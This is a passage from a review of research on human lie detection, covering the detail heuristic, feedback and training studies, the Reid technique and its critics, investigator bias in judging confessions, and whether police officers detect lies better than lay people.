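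Judges in these studies could get far above 56%, the accuracy that detail's average d of 0.3 allows, because detail was a much stronger cue than usual. In the fourth study, trained coders counted an average of 38 details in the true transcripts and 26 in the false ones, a d of 0.96. By the formula above, that allows 68% accuracy. The truth tellers had just walked to a bus stop to look for a woman called Michelle, while the liars had to make the walk up. People describing an opinion have no such event to recall, whether they are honest or lying.

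Verschuere and colleagues accept this limit. They claim success only for accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to give details. An honest person who has a poor memory or doesn't talk much would fail the test. They also warn that liars with more at stake may add details on purpose.

The last two studies in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* tested whether using one cue is better than using several. One group judged detail alone, while the other judged detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 new participants. They tested the single-cue method with and without an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict.

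| Instructions | Study 8 | Study 9 | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail alone, no explicit rule | 58.9% | – | 62.4% |
| Detail alone, explicit rule | – | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Four cues | 54.3% | 59.1% | 64.2% |

In the replication, judging by detail alone again worked better than using four cues when people were given the explicit rule, but the advantage shrank from 7 points to 3. The Bayes factor was 1.23, so the data fit a real difference only slightly better than no difference. Without the rule, the single cue did no better than four. The rule itself added nearly 5 points, so telling people what to do with a cue may help them more than telling them to ignore the others. That would also fit the complications experiment, where people had a cue but no rule.

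The replication compared these three groups only with one another, so it doesn't test the larger claim that judging by detail beats unguided judgement. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) did test that claim. However, Verschuere was one of the researchers, and the statements came from his earlier interviews. In the first study, with 109 people, judges who used the detail rule got 60.9% right and unguided judges got 52.6%. Watching videos rather than reading transcripts made no clear difference.

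For the second study, the researchers picked videos in which gaze was misleading because truth tellers tended to look away and liars looked at the interviewer. A second set of videos had no such difference.

| Videos | Detail rule | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze the same for lies and truths | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| Gaze misleading | 59.5% | 56.8% |

The advantage of the rule almost vanished with the misleading videos. Judges applied the rule 97% of the time, so the problem must have been in how they rated detail. Lob and colleagues think the misleading gaze affected judges who were supposed to ignore it. But the two sets of videos also differed in detail. The original interviewers had rated the truths at 7.0 and the lies at 3.0 for detail in the ordinary set, and at 6.5 and 4.5 in the misleading one. Detail therefore separated truths from lies less clearly in the misleading set, regardless of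 the speakers' gaze. Each set also contained only eight videos. A third study, with 144 people, again found that the rule improved accuracy but wasn't fully immune to misleading behaviour.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that lessons under 20 minutes don't work, since the detail rule takes only a minute or so to explain. Perhaps short lessons fail when they try to teach a skill, such as spotting seven kinds of behaviour, but can work when they replace a hard question ("Is this person lying?") with an easy one ("Is this account detailed?").

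### Why feedback alone teaches so little

People learn many tasks by finding out whether they were right. A 1996 meta-analysis of 607 results from all kinds of tasks found that feedback improved performance, with an average effect size of 0.41. For lie detection, Hauch and colleagues found an average of 0.189, and most of that came from one 1985 study. Without that study, the average falls to 0.062, and the true effect could easily be zero. In a 2007 experiment by Porter and colleagues, neither accurate nor false feedback improved accuracy.

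Hauch and colleagues suggest that people learn from feedback whether they were right, but not why. A judge who is told that they mistakenly believed a lie doesn't learn whether they went wrong by trusting the speaker's steady gaze, by overlooking the story's lack of detail, or through bad luck.

Weak cues make the problem much worse. Suppose a learner tries two cues on 20 practice statements, one that is right 56% of the time and one that is useless. The good cue will be right about 11 times and the useless one about 10. By chance, the useless cue will look better more than a third of the time, counting ties as half. It would take nearly 300 statements for a 56% cue to differ from guessing by two standard errors, and a real learner has dozens of possible cues to sort through.

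Students who are taught the cues don't have to find them on their own. Fiedler and Walka (1993) taught one group nonverbal and vocal cues and gave another group the same lesson plus feedback. The group with feedback improved compared with untrained judges, with an effect size of 1.495, one of the largest in the literature. An analysis of which cues people relied on suggested that they had learned to notice and use the right ones. Two other studies that combined cues with feedback found gains of 0.485 and 0.541.

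Fiedler and Walka's other group, which learned the nonverbal cues without feedback, improved by 1.360. Adding feedback increased this very little, so nearly all the improvement came from learning the cues. Similar lessons elsewhere average about 0.2. This course may have worked better because it included an unusual cue, discrepancies between channels, as when someone's voice doesn't match their face, or because the cues happened to suit the recordings.

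### Changing what the interviewer gets to see

All the courses described so far teach people to get more information from a statement that has already been given. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues instead trained interviewers to ask questions that make liars and truth tellers behave differently.

Suppose the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase from which someone stole a wallet. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints first, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. A trained interviewer withholds the evidence, asks for a full account, and then asks about the briefcase without revealing why. An innocent person who moved the briefcase will usually mention it, while a guilty one is more likely to deny having gone near it, which contradicts the fingerprints.

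In the experiment, 82 police trainees, half of whom had learned the technique, each interviewed one mock suspect. The trained half judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4%), and the untrained half judged 23 of 41 correctly (56.1%). With groups this small, the margin of error for the difference is wide, but even its low end (about 11 points) is well above the usual gain from training. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them.

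To reach 85% accuracy with one cue, a judge would need a cue with a d of about 2.1, seven times the average for details. No cue in ordinary recordings comes close to that. The trained interviewers produced such a cue by letting liars say something that the evidence could disprove. Each interviewer also judged only one suspect, as Brennen and Magnussen recommend. The technique requires evidence that the suspect doesn't know about and a chance to ask questions, and someone who has only a finished recording to judge has neither.

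## Why can training make people more suspicious without making them more accurate?

A lesson on how liars behave gives people new reasons to judge that someone is lying. If honest people behave in the same ways almost as often, trainees catch more liars but also accuse more honest people, so they are no more accurate overall. The best-known example is an experiment that used the training materials of John E. Reid and Associates, the company that teaches interrogation to American police.

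### Students trained with police materials

In the company's method, the Reid technique, an investigator first interviews the suspect and looks for signs of lying. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying and was involved in the crime, they then begin a nine-step interrogation aimed at getting a confession. An investigator who mistakes an innocent person's truthful answers for lies can therefore subject that person to an interrogation designed for guilty people.

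*El Entrenamiento de los Policías Para Detectar Mentiras* (Alonso, Masip and colleagues, 2009), a critical review of police training, describes the signs of lying that investigators learn. Liars supposedly lean back, fidget with their hair or clothes, tap their feet and take longer to answer. They are also said to avoid the interviewer's eyes or to stare to compensate, so a suspect can look guilty by doing either.

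In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong tested whether learning such signs helps. Sixteen people either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or did something similar but innocent. All had an incentive to deny involvement, and the researchers filmed their interrogations. Forty students then judged the recordings, half of them after training with the Reid manual and videotape. Each student watched eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent.

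The untrained students got 56% right and the trained students 46%. Even so, the trained students were more confident, averaging 6.55 on a ten-point scale compared with 5.91, and they cited more reasons for their judgements. They were also more inclined to judge that people were lying.

The evidence that the training did harm is weaker than these percentages suggest. Each student judged eight suspects, so a 10-point drop is less than one extra mistake per student. Hauch and colleagues calculated an effect of −0.67, and with 20 people in each group the margin of error runs from about −1.3 to just below zero. It was also the lowest of the 30 results in their meta-analysis, and the most extreme result in any collection is usually partly due to luck. The experiment is good evidence that the lesson didn't help these students and that they didn't realize it hadn't helped.

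Reid training might plausibly have made people worse at detecting lies, because it may teach them the wrong cues. According to Alonso and colleagues, Blair and Kooi compared the Reid cues in 2004 with the behaviours that actually distinguish lies from truths and found almost no overlap. They warned that people with this training might become less accurate. In 2006, Vrij, Mann and Fisher put the 15 questions from the Reid interview to 40 mock suspects. Guilty and innocent suspects did not differ reliably on 11 of the questions, and on the other four they differed reliably in the opposite direction to the Reid manual's prediction.

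### The company's reply

John E. Reid and Associates, in *What False Confession Experts, Defense Attorneys and Academicians Say About the Reid*, argues that laboratory studies don't apply to real interviews. It says that students in a mock crime have little to lose, and that the interviewers aren't trained investigators and don't use investigators' structured questions. It also says that researchers rarely establish how a suspect normally behaves and ignore context, such as whether a gesture fits what the suspect is saying.

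Some of this criticism of Kassin and Fong is fair. Their lesson was a condensed version of the real course, their interviews were short, and their mock suspects did not risk prison.

A cue is useful if it is more common in lies than in truths, and most of the Reid cues don't pass this test. John E. Reid and Associates also objects that researchers wrongly assume some behaviours are unique to lying, but the experiments don't need that assumption. The company's *Clarifying Misrepresentations About Law Enforcement Interrogation Techniques* (2023) agrees that no behaviour is unique to lying, and advises investigators to compare suspects with their own normal behaviour, look for clusters of signs, and consider the evidence in the case.

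The same document cites research in support of the technique, but much of it shows something else. In one Spanish study, 97.9% of people who had learned the Reid signs correctly told an innocent suspect from a guilty one, but the study had only two suspects, and both transcripts came from the Reid manual. Masip, who led the study, also worked on the Spanish review. Alonso and colleagues explain that the study was meant to test whether the manual teaches anything beyond common sense. Among students who had not learned the signs, 69% also picked out the guilty suspect. In a second study, 83 students who didn't know the technique rated how guilty various answers sounded, and they agreed with the manual on 12 of the 15 questions. The researchers concluded that the course teaches people what they already believe.

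The company also cites ten studies in which judges did much better when they knew something about the situation. But these studies varied only the background information and kept the speakers' behaviour the same for everyone, so the improvement can't have come from reading that behaviour better.

In another study that John E. Reid and Associates cites, five federal agents questioned 89 people who might have cheated and judged 87 of them correctly. Non-experts who watched recordings of the interviews were right 93.6% of the time. The agents evidently asked very good questions, but people with no expertise could judge the answers almost as well as the agents did.

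John E. Reid and Associates' *Another example of how false confession experts misrepresent the Reid Technique* cites a 2006 study by Hartwig as evidence for training in behaviour analysis. This is apparently the experiment in which police trainees learned to withhold evidence from suspects. The trainees succeeded by catching suspects in contradictions, not by interpreting posture or eye contact.

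Studies of real suspects address the company's objections more directly. In 1994, Horvath, Jayne and Buckley (the last two are also co-authors of the Reid manual) showed 60 recorded interviews to four people experienced in the Reid method. The four correctly classified 78% of the truthful suspects and 66% of the liars, and left about 15% of suspects undecided.

Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty. The researchers relied on confessions, or on the opinions of two other evaluators who watched the same interviews. But two groups of people who watch the same nervous suspect may agree that he is guilty and both be wrong. Alonso and colleagues consider this the study's most serious flaw.

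Blair (2009) is better evidence for the company because it compared people with Reid training to an untrained group. Both groups watched interviews with suspects in real theft cases, and the trained group did much better.

Kassin and Fong's experiment and Blair's had opposite results, and both were small. Kassin and Fong knew exactly who was guilty, but their suspects had little at stake. Blair used real cases, in which suspects had a lot at stake but guilt is harder to establish. The two experiments also used different recordings, and a cue that works for one set of speakers can fail for another. Reid training might help people judge some real suspects, but these experiments don't show that it makes people accurate in general or that it always makes them worse.

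### Catching more liars with the same skill

A course can look successful just by making people more suspicious. Suppose it leaves the average judge's ability to tell lies from truths (d′) at 0.20 but replaces the usual bias towards answering "truth" with an equally strong bias towards answering "lie". Lie accuracy then rises from 47% to 61%, truth accuracy falls from 61% to 47%, and overall accuracy stays at 54%.

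The two changes cancel out only because half of the statements are lies. The next table shows the effect of the same course when the proportion of lies is different.

| Share of statements that are lies | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 75% | 50.5% | 57.5% |

If only 10% of statements are lies, then after the course the judge catches 14 more lies per 1,000 statements but wrongly accuses an additional 126 honest people.

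If 75% of statements are lies, the same course seems to improve accuracy by 7 points. According to Alonso and colleagues, many American officers say that about three-quarters of the people they interrogate lie to them, though there is no scientific evidence for this. If that figure were right, an officer who had only become more suspicious would judge correctly more often, and one who disbelieved everybody would be right 75% of the time.

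Greater suspicion can also look like greater accuracy in published research. In 2002, Blair and McCamey showed students ten of Horvath's recordings. After a lesson on the Reid interview, students judged eight suspects correctly on average, up from seven, while an untrained group stayed at seven. But the researchers didn't report how many of the ten suspects were lying. If most of them were, greater suspicion could explain the whole improvement. The students also saw the same recordings twice, and the trained group had a week between tests while the untrained group had a day.

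### Signs of lying and signs of truth

Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2009), in *Training to detect what?*, ran two experiments to test whether any lesson about deception makes people suspicious or whether it depends on what the lesson tells them to look for. Participants judged ten filmed statements, half of them lies, before and after a lesson. One group learned useless cues presented as signs of lying, and another learned useless cues presented as signs of truth. A control group heard a lecture on an unrelated subject.

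In both experiments, people who had learned signs of lying made "lie" judgements more often after the lesson, and people who had learned signs of truth made them less often. The control group didn't change. No group clearly favoured "lie" or "truth" before the lesson, but afterwards the first group favoured "lie" and the second favoured "truth". Both trained groups also became more confident, while the control group did not.

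Practice can't explain these results, because the control group took the same tests. The same kind of lesson can make people more suspicious or more trusting, depending on which answer the cues point to.

Masip and colleagues suggest that courses should put more emphasis on signs of truth to offset the usual bias, though they add that weak cues make any good course difficult to design. Teaching signs of both truth and deception could well restore the balance between "truth" and "lie" judgements. But this only moves response bias (c) back towards zero, and people's ability to tell lies from truths (d′) won't increase unless the cues are valid.

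### What bogus training adds

Some courses might improve accuracy even though their cues are useless. Levine and colleagues suspected that people who have just had a lesson examine statements more critically, whatever they were taught. In four studies published in 2005, they therefore compared training in nonverbal behaviour with both bogus training and no training.

In Study 1, the group with bogus training was the most accurate, but this advantage did not appear again in Study 2. If it were reliable, it would be awkward for the whole field, because it would mean that a meaningless lesson can produce the kind of gain that researchers attribute to the cues they teach.

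In Study 3, which involved no training, the researchers coded how the speakers in the recordings behaved when they lied and when they told the truth. This showed which cues were valid in those recordings.

In Study 4, Levine and colleagues built a lesson from the results and tested it on the same recordings. This time the groups differed as predicted. But the lesson taught judges the behaviour of the very people they were about to watch, a huge advantage that no police course can offer. Even so, the researchers concluded that valid training doesn't improve accuracy much more than bogus training does, and they found that the effects varied greatly from one statement to the next.

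These studies show why an untrained control group isn't enough. The difference between trained and untrained people has two parts:

trained − untrained = (trained − bogus) + (bogus − untrained)

The gain measured after training combines what the cues contribute with the effect of having had any lesson at all, including extra effort and closer attention. Suppose that untrained people get 54% right, people with bogus training 57%, and people with real training 58%. In a study without the bogus-training group, the cues would appear to add 4 percentage points, although they added only 1.

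The numbers in that example are invented, and Study 2 is a reason to doubt that bogus training usually helps that much. But most estimates of training's effect, including the average gain of about 4 points, come from comparisons with untrained people, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on the content of the course. The two facial-training experiments with a bogus group, by Jordan and colleagues and by Zloteanu and colleagues, found no benefit over either comparison group.

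The cues taught to a bogus-training group also matter, because Masip's experiments show that useless cues can push judgements towards "lie" or "truth". If the real course teaches signs of lying and the bogus course teaches signs of truth, the two groups will differ in suspicion even if neither has learned anything. Researchers should therefore make sure both courses push judgements in the same direction, and report accuracy for lies and truths separately.

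### Where the suspicion comes from

Alonso and colleagues think trainees become suspicious because they search only for signs of lying. Once they find one, they conclude that the speaker is lying and don't look for anything that might suggest honesty. Honest people also fidget and hesitate, so trainees who look hard enough will usually find such a sign.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that five behaviours each appear in 35% of lies and 30% of truths, independently of one another. The table compares three ways of using them, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

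| When the judge answers "lie" | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular behaviour appears | 35% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Any of the five appears | 88% | 83% | 52.6% |
| At least three of the five appear | 24% | 16% | 53.6% |

A judge who learns five cues instead of one, and treats any of them as proof, accuses 83% of honest people rather than 30%, with practically the same overall accuracy. A longer list of cues can therefore make people much more suspicious even if their general opinion of others hasn't changed.

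The last row resembles the Reid company's advice to look for clusters. Requiring several signs stops the judge from being too suspicious, and in this example even makes the judge too trusting. But accuracy rises by only one point, because the five cues are weak even in combination.

Masip's experiments support this explanation more than the other explanations. If it is right, people who search for signs of truth should become more trusting, and they did. In the first experiment, trained participants also noticed more of the cues they had learned, and the number they noticed was related to their judgements. But their judgements may also have affected what they noticed, since someone who already thinks a speaker is lying may see more fidgeting.

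A course might also lead people to expect more lies. When a judge can barely tell lies from truths, even a slightly higher expectation should have a large effect. If a share p of the statements are lies, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is

best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For an ideal judge with a d′ of 0.20 who believes that half of all statements are lies (p = 0.50), the best criterion, c, is zero. If the judge comes to believe that 55% are lies (p = 0.55), the best c becomes −1.0, and the judge would label 86% of lies and 82% of truths as lies. Real people don't calculate like this, but the example shows that expectations can easily outweigh such weak evidence.

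None of these experiments separates a one-sided search from a change in expectations. People taught signs of lying may come to expect many liars, and people taught signs of truth may come to expect few, so both explanations predict what Masip's team observed. Kassin and Fong told their observers only that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying, so the observers' expectations could still differ widely. A better test would be to tell everyone that exactly half of the statements were lies. If trained people still answered "lie" more often, a change in expectations would be a much less likely explanation.

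Closer scrutiny, unlike suspicion alone, ought to help people tell lies from truths. When half the statements are lies, suspicion alone barely changes overall accuracy, so it can't easily explain why the group given bogus training did best in Levine's first study. Closer scrutiny could explain that result, but luck seems more likely after the second study. Scrutiny also can't explain why two groups in the same experiment moved in opposite directions after similar lessons. Kassin and Fong's trained students cited more reasons for their judgements but were less accurate than untrained students.

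### Why trained people feel more certain

Confidence rose after training in both Kassin and Fong's experiment and Masip's. The cues taught in Masip's experiment were useless, but confidence rose whether people had become more suspicious or more trusting, so it evidently didn't depend on getting better at the task. In the Portsmouth experiment on complications, trained people also believed that the lesson had made them more accurate, although it hadn't.

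One likely explanation is that training teaches people cues they can cite as reasons for suspicion. A trained judge who notices a shifted posture, a late answer and an averted gaze has what feels like a stronger case than an untrained judge, who may have only a vague feeling that somebody is lying. But if none of the cues is valid, noticing more of them doesn't make the judgment more accurate.

Kassin and Fong's results fit this explanation, since trained students gave more reasons for their judgments and were more confident in them. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasons caused the confidence. Completing a course might have been enough to make students more confident. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same lesson and ask only some of them to list reasons before rating their confidence.

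Familiar cues may make the effect stronger. If the Reid signs match what most people already believe, a course mainly confirms those beliefs for trainees. Alonso and colleagues think such training can only strengthen mistaken beliefs and may also raise confidence.

Alonso and colleagues cite two meta-analyses and conclude that there is no real relationship between confidence and accuracy in lie detection. A supervisor who relies on the most confident investigator is therefore no more likely to get the right answer, and the whole team may sound surer after a course.

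Mistakes are also harder to correct when investigators are confident in their judgement. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe a common assumption that if an innocent person confesses, the authorities will eventually notice. John E. Reid and Associates acknowledges that innocent people will occasionally be interrogated, and tells investigators to ease off or stop when a suspect seems innocent. But its signs of innocence include looking the interrogator straight in the eye, leaning forward and denying the accusation forcefully. So an investigator who misread a suspect's behaviour in the interview has to read the same person's behaviour again to discover the mistake.

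## Are police officers and other professionals better at detecting lies?

Police officers are on average no more accurate than students when judging the same recordings, though they tend to be more suspicious and more confident. The evidence on serious lies is more favourable to the police, but few researchers have been able to show such lies to both officers and lay people.

### Professionals and lay people on average

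In 2006, Aamodt and Custer pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Professionals such as police officers, judges and psychologists were right 55.5% of the time, and students and other citizens were right 54.2% of the time. Years of experience had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.08).

Averages like these can mislead, because the two groups mostly judged different recordings and one set of lies may be easier to detect than another. Bond and DePaulo therefore looked separately at 19 studies in which professionals and lay people judged the same statements. Across 20 comparisons the effect size was −0.025, a tiny difference in favour of the lay people, with a confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.055. If one standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, as in the earlier conversions, the upper end of that interval gives professionals an advantage of only about half a percentage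 point. The interval is probably too narrow, because Bond and DePaulo assumed that every study estimates the same difference, but it would have to be many times wider to include a large advantage.

In the full data set, including studies that tested only one group, professionals got 54.5% right and lay people 53.3%. Adjusting for differences between the studies, such as whether judges could hear the sender, cut the gap to half a percentage point. Professionals also believed fewer of the statements (52%, compared with 56% for lay people), and adjustment did not shrink that gap.

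Bond and DePaulo's "experts" include police officers, auditors, job interviewers, psychiatrists and criminals, so one occupation could be good at detecting lies even though the experts' average advantage over non-experts is near zero.

### Investigator bias

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, asked whether training and police experience make people better at telling lies from truths or only change how often they answer "lie". They first reanalysed earlier studies with signal detection methods. Neither training nor experience had improved people's ability to tell lies from truths, but both seemed to make them answer "lie" more often, a tendency the paper called "investigator bias".

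They then showed Kassin and Fong's recordings of mock suspects to 44 police investigators, 25 from Florida and 19 from Ontario. They compared the investigators with 20 untrained students and 20 students who had learned the Reid signs of lying, apparently the same 40 students as in the original experiment. As in that experiment, each person judged eight suspects without knowing exactly how many were lying.

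The investigators did no better than the students in overall accuracy or in distinguishing lies from truth. They were more confident than either group of students. Meissner and Kassin found that people with more training and experience were more inclined to judge that suspects were lying.

The experiment is too small to show on its own whether the investigators were more accurate than the students. With eight judgements per person, chance could shift the difference between the investigators and either group of students by about 9 points either way, so a moderate police advantage could have gone unnoticed. Bond and DePaulo's comparisons make such an advantage unlikely. The finding of greater suspicion is easier to believe because it appeared in the reanalysis, the new experiment and Bond and DePaulo's larger collection.

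### True and false confessions

When a suspect denies a crime, judging that he is lying means judging that he is guilty, so experiments with denials can't show whether officers distrust people in general or presume that suspects are guilty. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, used confessions to distinguish the two. Officers who distrust people in general should reject more confessions than students do, while officers who presume guilt should accept more.

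The researchers asked 17 men in a Massachusetts prison to confess on camera twice. In one interview, each man described the crime he was in prison for. In the other, he invented a confession to another prisoner's crime after hearing a one- or two-sentence description of it and thinking for a couple of minutes. The final tape showed ten of the men, five giving true confessions and five giving false ones. Fifty-seven investigators from Florida and Texas and 61 students judged the confessions, some from video and some from sound alone. The d′ values in the table are calculated from each group's average rates.

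| Group | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Overall accuracy | d′ | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, video | 55.9% | 50.3% | 53.4% | 0.14 | 6.18 |
| Students, sound only | 70.0% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 0.73 | 6.25 |
| Investigators, video | 57.9% | 73.6% | 42.1% | −0.43 | 7.65 |
| Investigators, sound only | 69.7% | 60.7% | 54.5% | 0.24 | 7.06 |

Overall, the students judged 58.8% of the confessions correctly and the investigators 48.3%. Both groups believed about 63% of the true confessions, but the investigators believed 67% of the false ones and the students 46%. This fits a presumption of guilt rather than a general distrust of what people say.

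The investigators who watched the video believed false confessions more often than true ones. This is weak evidence that police work causes the pattern, because the video had only five false confessions and one or two convincing prisoners could produce this result. But the students judged the same ten men, so the choice of prisoners can't fully explain why the investigators did worse.

The investigators with more years of service were less accurate (r = −0.26) and believed more false confessions (r = 0.37). Those with special training in interviewing or detecting deception also believed more false confessions (r = 0.27) but were not reliably less accurate. With 57 people, a correlation of −0.26 is barely distinguishable from zero, and officers with long careers may differ from newer ones in other ways.

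The investigators may have been biased toward believing confessions because most real confessions are presumably true. An officer who usually believes them will usually be right on the job, but will often be wrong in a laboratory where half are false. To test this explanation, Kassin and colleagues showed the ten videos to 20 other investigators and 21 other students, and told them beforehand that exactly half of the confessions were true.

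The bias disappeared when investigators were given this instruction. They believed 51.5% of the confessions and students believed 49.5%, so the earlier difference probably came from what the investigators expected. The investigators were 48.5% accurate and the students 53.8%, and neither group did reliably better than guessing. The investigators scored 6 points higher than those who had watched the same videos without the instruction, but with groups of this size, chance could easily explain the difference.

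Confidence fell slightly in both groups after the instruction. It remained much higher among investigators (7.03) than among students (5.74), although the investigators' accuracy was now no better than chance. In both experiments, more confident people were, if anything, less accurate.

Kassin and colleagues acknowledge that prisoners may be unusually skilled liars and that these prisoners had little to lose. The investigators also couldn't ask questions or check facts. Those conditions were the same for the students, so they don't explain why the students did better. But the study doesn't show whether officers have a skill that appears only when someone is telling a serious lie.

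### Groups that scored higher

The best-known evidence for professional skill comes from a 1991 experiment by Ekman and O'Sullivan. They tested 509 people in seven groups, including judges, psychiatrists, polygraph examiners and students. The participants watched ten women describe pleasant feelings about a film they were watching. Half the women were watching a nature film, and the others were hiding their distress at gruesome scenes. The 34 US Secret Service agents got 64% right. No other group did clearly better than guessing, and the students got 53%.

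In 1999, Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank used recordings of ten men who were lying or telling the truth about their opinions. A group of federal officers got 73% right and a group of sheriffs 67%, but a mixed group of other law enforcement officers got only 51%. Psychologists with a special interest in deception did about as well as the sheriffs. No group of lay people took part. The researchers had sought out people with a special interest in deception or skill at detecting it, so even if the high scores reflect real ability, that ability may not have come from the job.

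Bond and DePaulo think luck is the most plausible explanation for the occasional score of around 70%. They point out that such scores come from tests with few statements and that only some of the groups tested achieve them. But luck among the judges doesn't easily explain the Secret Service result. With 34 agents and 39 students judging ten women each, an 11-point gap is about three times its standard error, which is large even for the best of several groups. The choice of women is a bigger weakness, because all the agents judged the same ten, and a habit that happened to suit those women could fail with others. Kassin and colleagues also note that their students reached the same 64% when judging prisoners' confessions from audio alone.

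### Lies with serious consequences

Researchers who think the police are better at detecting lies than the averages suggest often object, as the Reid company does, that people who lie in experiments have little to lose. In the 2003 meta-analysis of cues, the differences between lies and truths were larger when people were strongly motivated or were lying about something they had done wrong.

Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) tested the argument with recordings of real suspects in police interviews, using passages that other evidence had shown to be true or false. Ninety-nine British police officers got 65% right. Officers who reported more experience interviewing suspects did better, one of the few findings to suggest that experience helps. In five studies by the same research group, all using recordings of police interviews, average accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%.

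Lay people did not judge any of these recordings, because the researchers weren't allowed to show them to the public, so nobody knows whether the officers were skilled or the lies were easy to detect. The officers also judged individual passages, some true and some false, from guilty suspects, which is a different task from deciding which of several suspects is innocent.

*Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) combined 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than officers who judged low-stakes ones. This suggests that high-stakes lies are easier for officers to detect, but it doesn't show that officers detect them better than other people do, because the comparison is only among police. The analysis includes all five of the police-interview studies, but does not seem to include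 a 2001 study by Vrij and Mann, in which officers watched people appeal for help in finding relatives they had in fact killed. Those officers did no better than chance.

Bond and DePaulo's evidence on motivation is mixed. In experiments that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, judges were slightly more accurate with motivated senders (d = 0.17). In comparisons between studies, accuracy was almost the same with motivated senders (53.9%) and unmotivated ones (53.4%). Judges believed motivated senders less often, perhaps because people who badly want to be believed can look nervous even when honest. A laboratory cash prize is a much smaller incentive than avoiding a murder conviction, so these figures don't rule out that very serious lies are easier to detect.

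The most useful study is *High stakes lies* (Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft, 2015), because it combined real, serious lies with a comparison group. Like Vrij and Mann, the researchers used public appeals about missing or murdered relatives, collecting 36 from news sites. In 18 of them, the speaker was later convicted of involvement in the relative's death or kidnapping. In the other 18, a court convicted someone else or the relative turned up with no sign of a crime.

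Seventy British police officers got 72% right and 37 students got 68%, a statistically significant difference. The students' score is more surprising, because they had no police experience yet did better than most of the professional groups in earlier research and about as well as the officers who had judged police interviews. Most of the improvement over the usual 54% therefore seems to come from the material they judged rather than from their profession.

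The appeals may have been easier to judge because participants read a short summary before each clip, which included the speaker's relationship to the victim and whether police had found a body. Someone who knows that partners commit many domestic murders could use that information without noticing anything about the speaker's behaviour.

The officers' 4-point advantage doesn't seem to come from experience questioning suspects. Detectives, who do this routinely, were no more accurate than firearms officers, who don't, and years of service were unrelated to accuracy (r = −0.09). Officers did better than students on the deceptive appeals, but the groups did not differ significantly on the honest ones. Students were more accurate with honest speakers than with liars, while detectives were more accurate with liars. Some of the officers' success with liars may therefore reflect greater suspicion,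 but their higher overall accuracy suggests that they were also slightly better at distinguishing lies from truth.

Familiarity with the cases might also have helped the officers. Detectives recognised an average of 3.5 cases, firearms officers 2.4 and students 1.1. Wright Whelan and colleagues left recognised cases out of the scores, but people may half remember a news story without realising it. The students were also much younger than the officers and mostly women, though earlier research gives little reason to expect age or sex to matter.

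Also contrary to the usual findings, more confident judgements were more often correct, and the majority verdict on each speaker was right in 92% of cases. Combining many independent judgements can evidently help far more than choosing a police officer over a student when the material contains usable information.

Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft (2017) argue that findings consistently show police officers can detect high-stakes lies. There is evidence that officers' accuracy is well above chance with some real material, but much less evidence that they do better than other people with the same material. When both groups watched real appeals, the difference was small.

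### When officers lean towards "lie"

Officers may not be more suspicious of everyone. Masip and Herrero (2017), in *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity*, gave 210 Spanish officers and 77 students ten short written stories in which someone denied wrongdoing. Five were about police matters, such as arson or murder, and five were about private matters, such as infidelity. Each story contained one piece of evidence that the person was lying and one that the person was honest. The stories had no correct answer, so the experiment measured only whether participants tended to believe or disbelieve the denials.

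| Share of "lie" answers | Students | New officers | Experienced officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police matters | 32.0% | 40.4% | 36.1% |
| Private matters | 46.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |

Officers answered "lie" more often than students when judging stories about police matters, but not when judging stories about private matters. All the groups still answered "truth" more often than "lie". Both groups of officers were more confident than the students in their judgments of both kinds of story.

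The difference is small and weakly supported. Experienced officers, considered separately, did not differ reliably from students. In a pilot test, a different group of students answered "lie" to the same police stories 48% of the time. The two student groups therefore differed more from each other than the officers did from the students in the main experiment.

If the effect is real, it doesn't depend on long service, since half of the new officers had been in the job for less than a year. In an earlier experiment that Masip and Herrero describe, new officers judged filmed statements about a theft much as experienced officers did. They were generally less suspicious than experienced officers, but equally suspicious in police situations. New officers may pick up this attitude in training or from their idea of how a real officer should behave.

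Masip and Herrero explain their results with the adaptive lie detector theory, which the psychologist Chris Street proposed in 2015. According to this theory, people who can't tell from a statement whether it is true make an informed guess based on the situation. Ordinary people guess "truth" because most of what they hear is true, while officers guess "lie" more often at work because they expect more lies there. The confession experiment fits the theory well, because the investigators' bias disappeared once they knew how many of the confessions were false.

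Guessing based on an expectation of how often suspects lie reduces mistakes only if that expectation is accurate. Officers base theirs partly on their own earlier judgements, which may have been wrong.

### Why experience teaches so little

Practice improves judgement only if there is something to learn and people find out when they were wrong. Police work often meets neither condition, so an officer may question thousands of people over a career without getting better at detecting lies.

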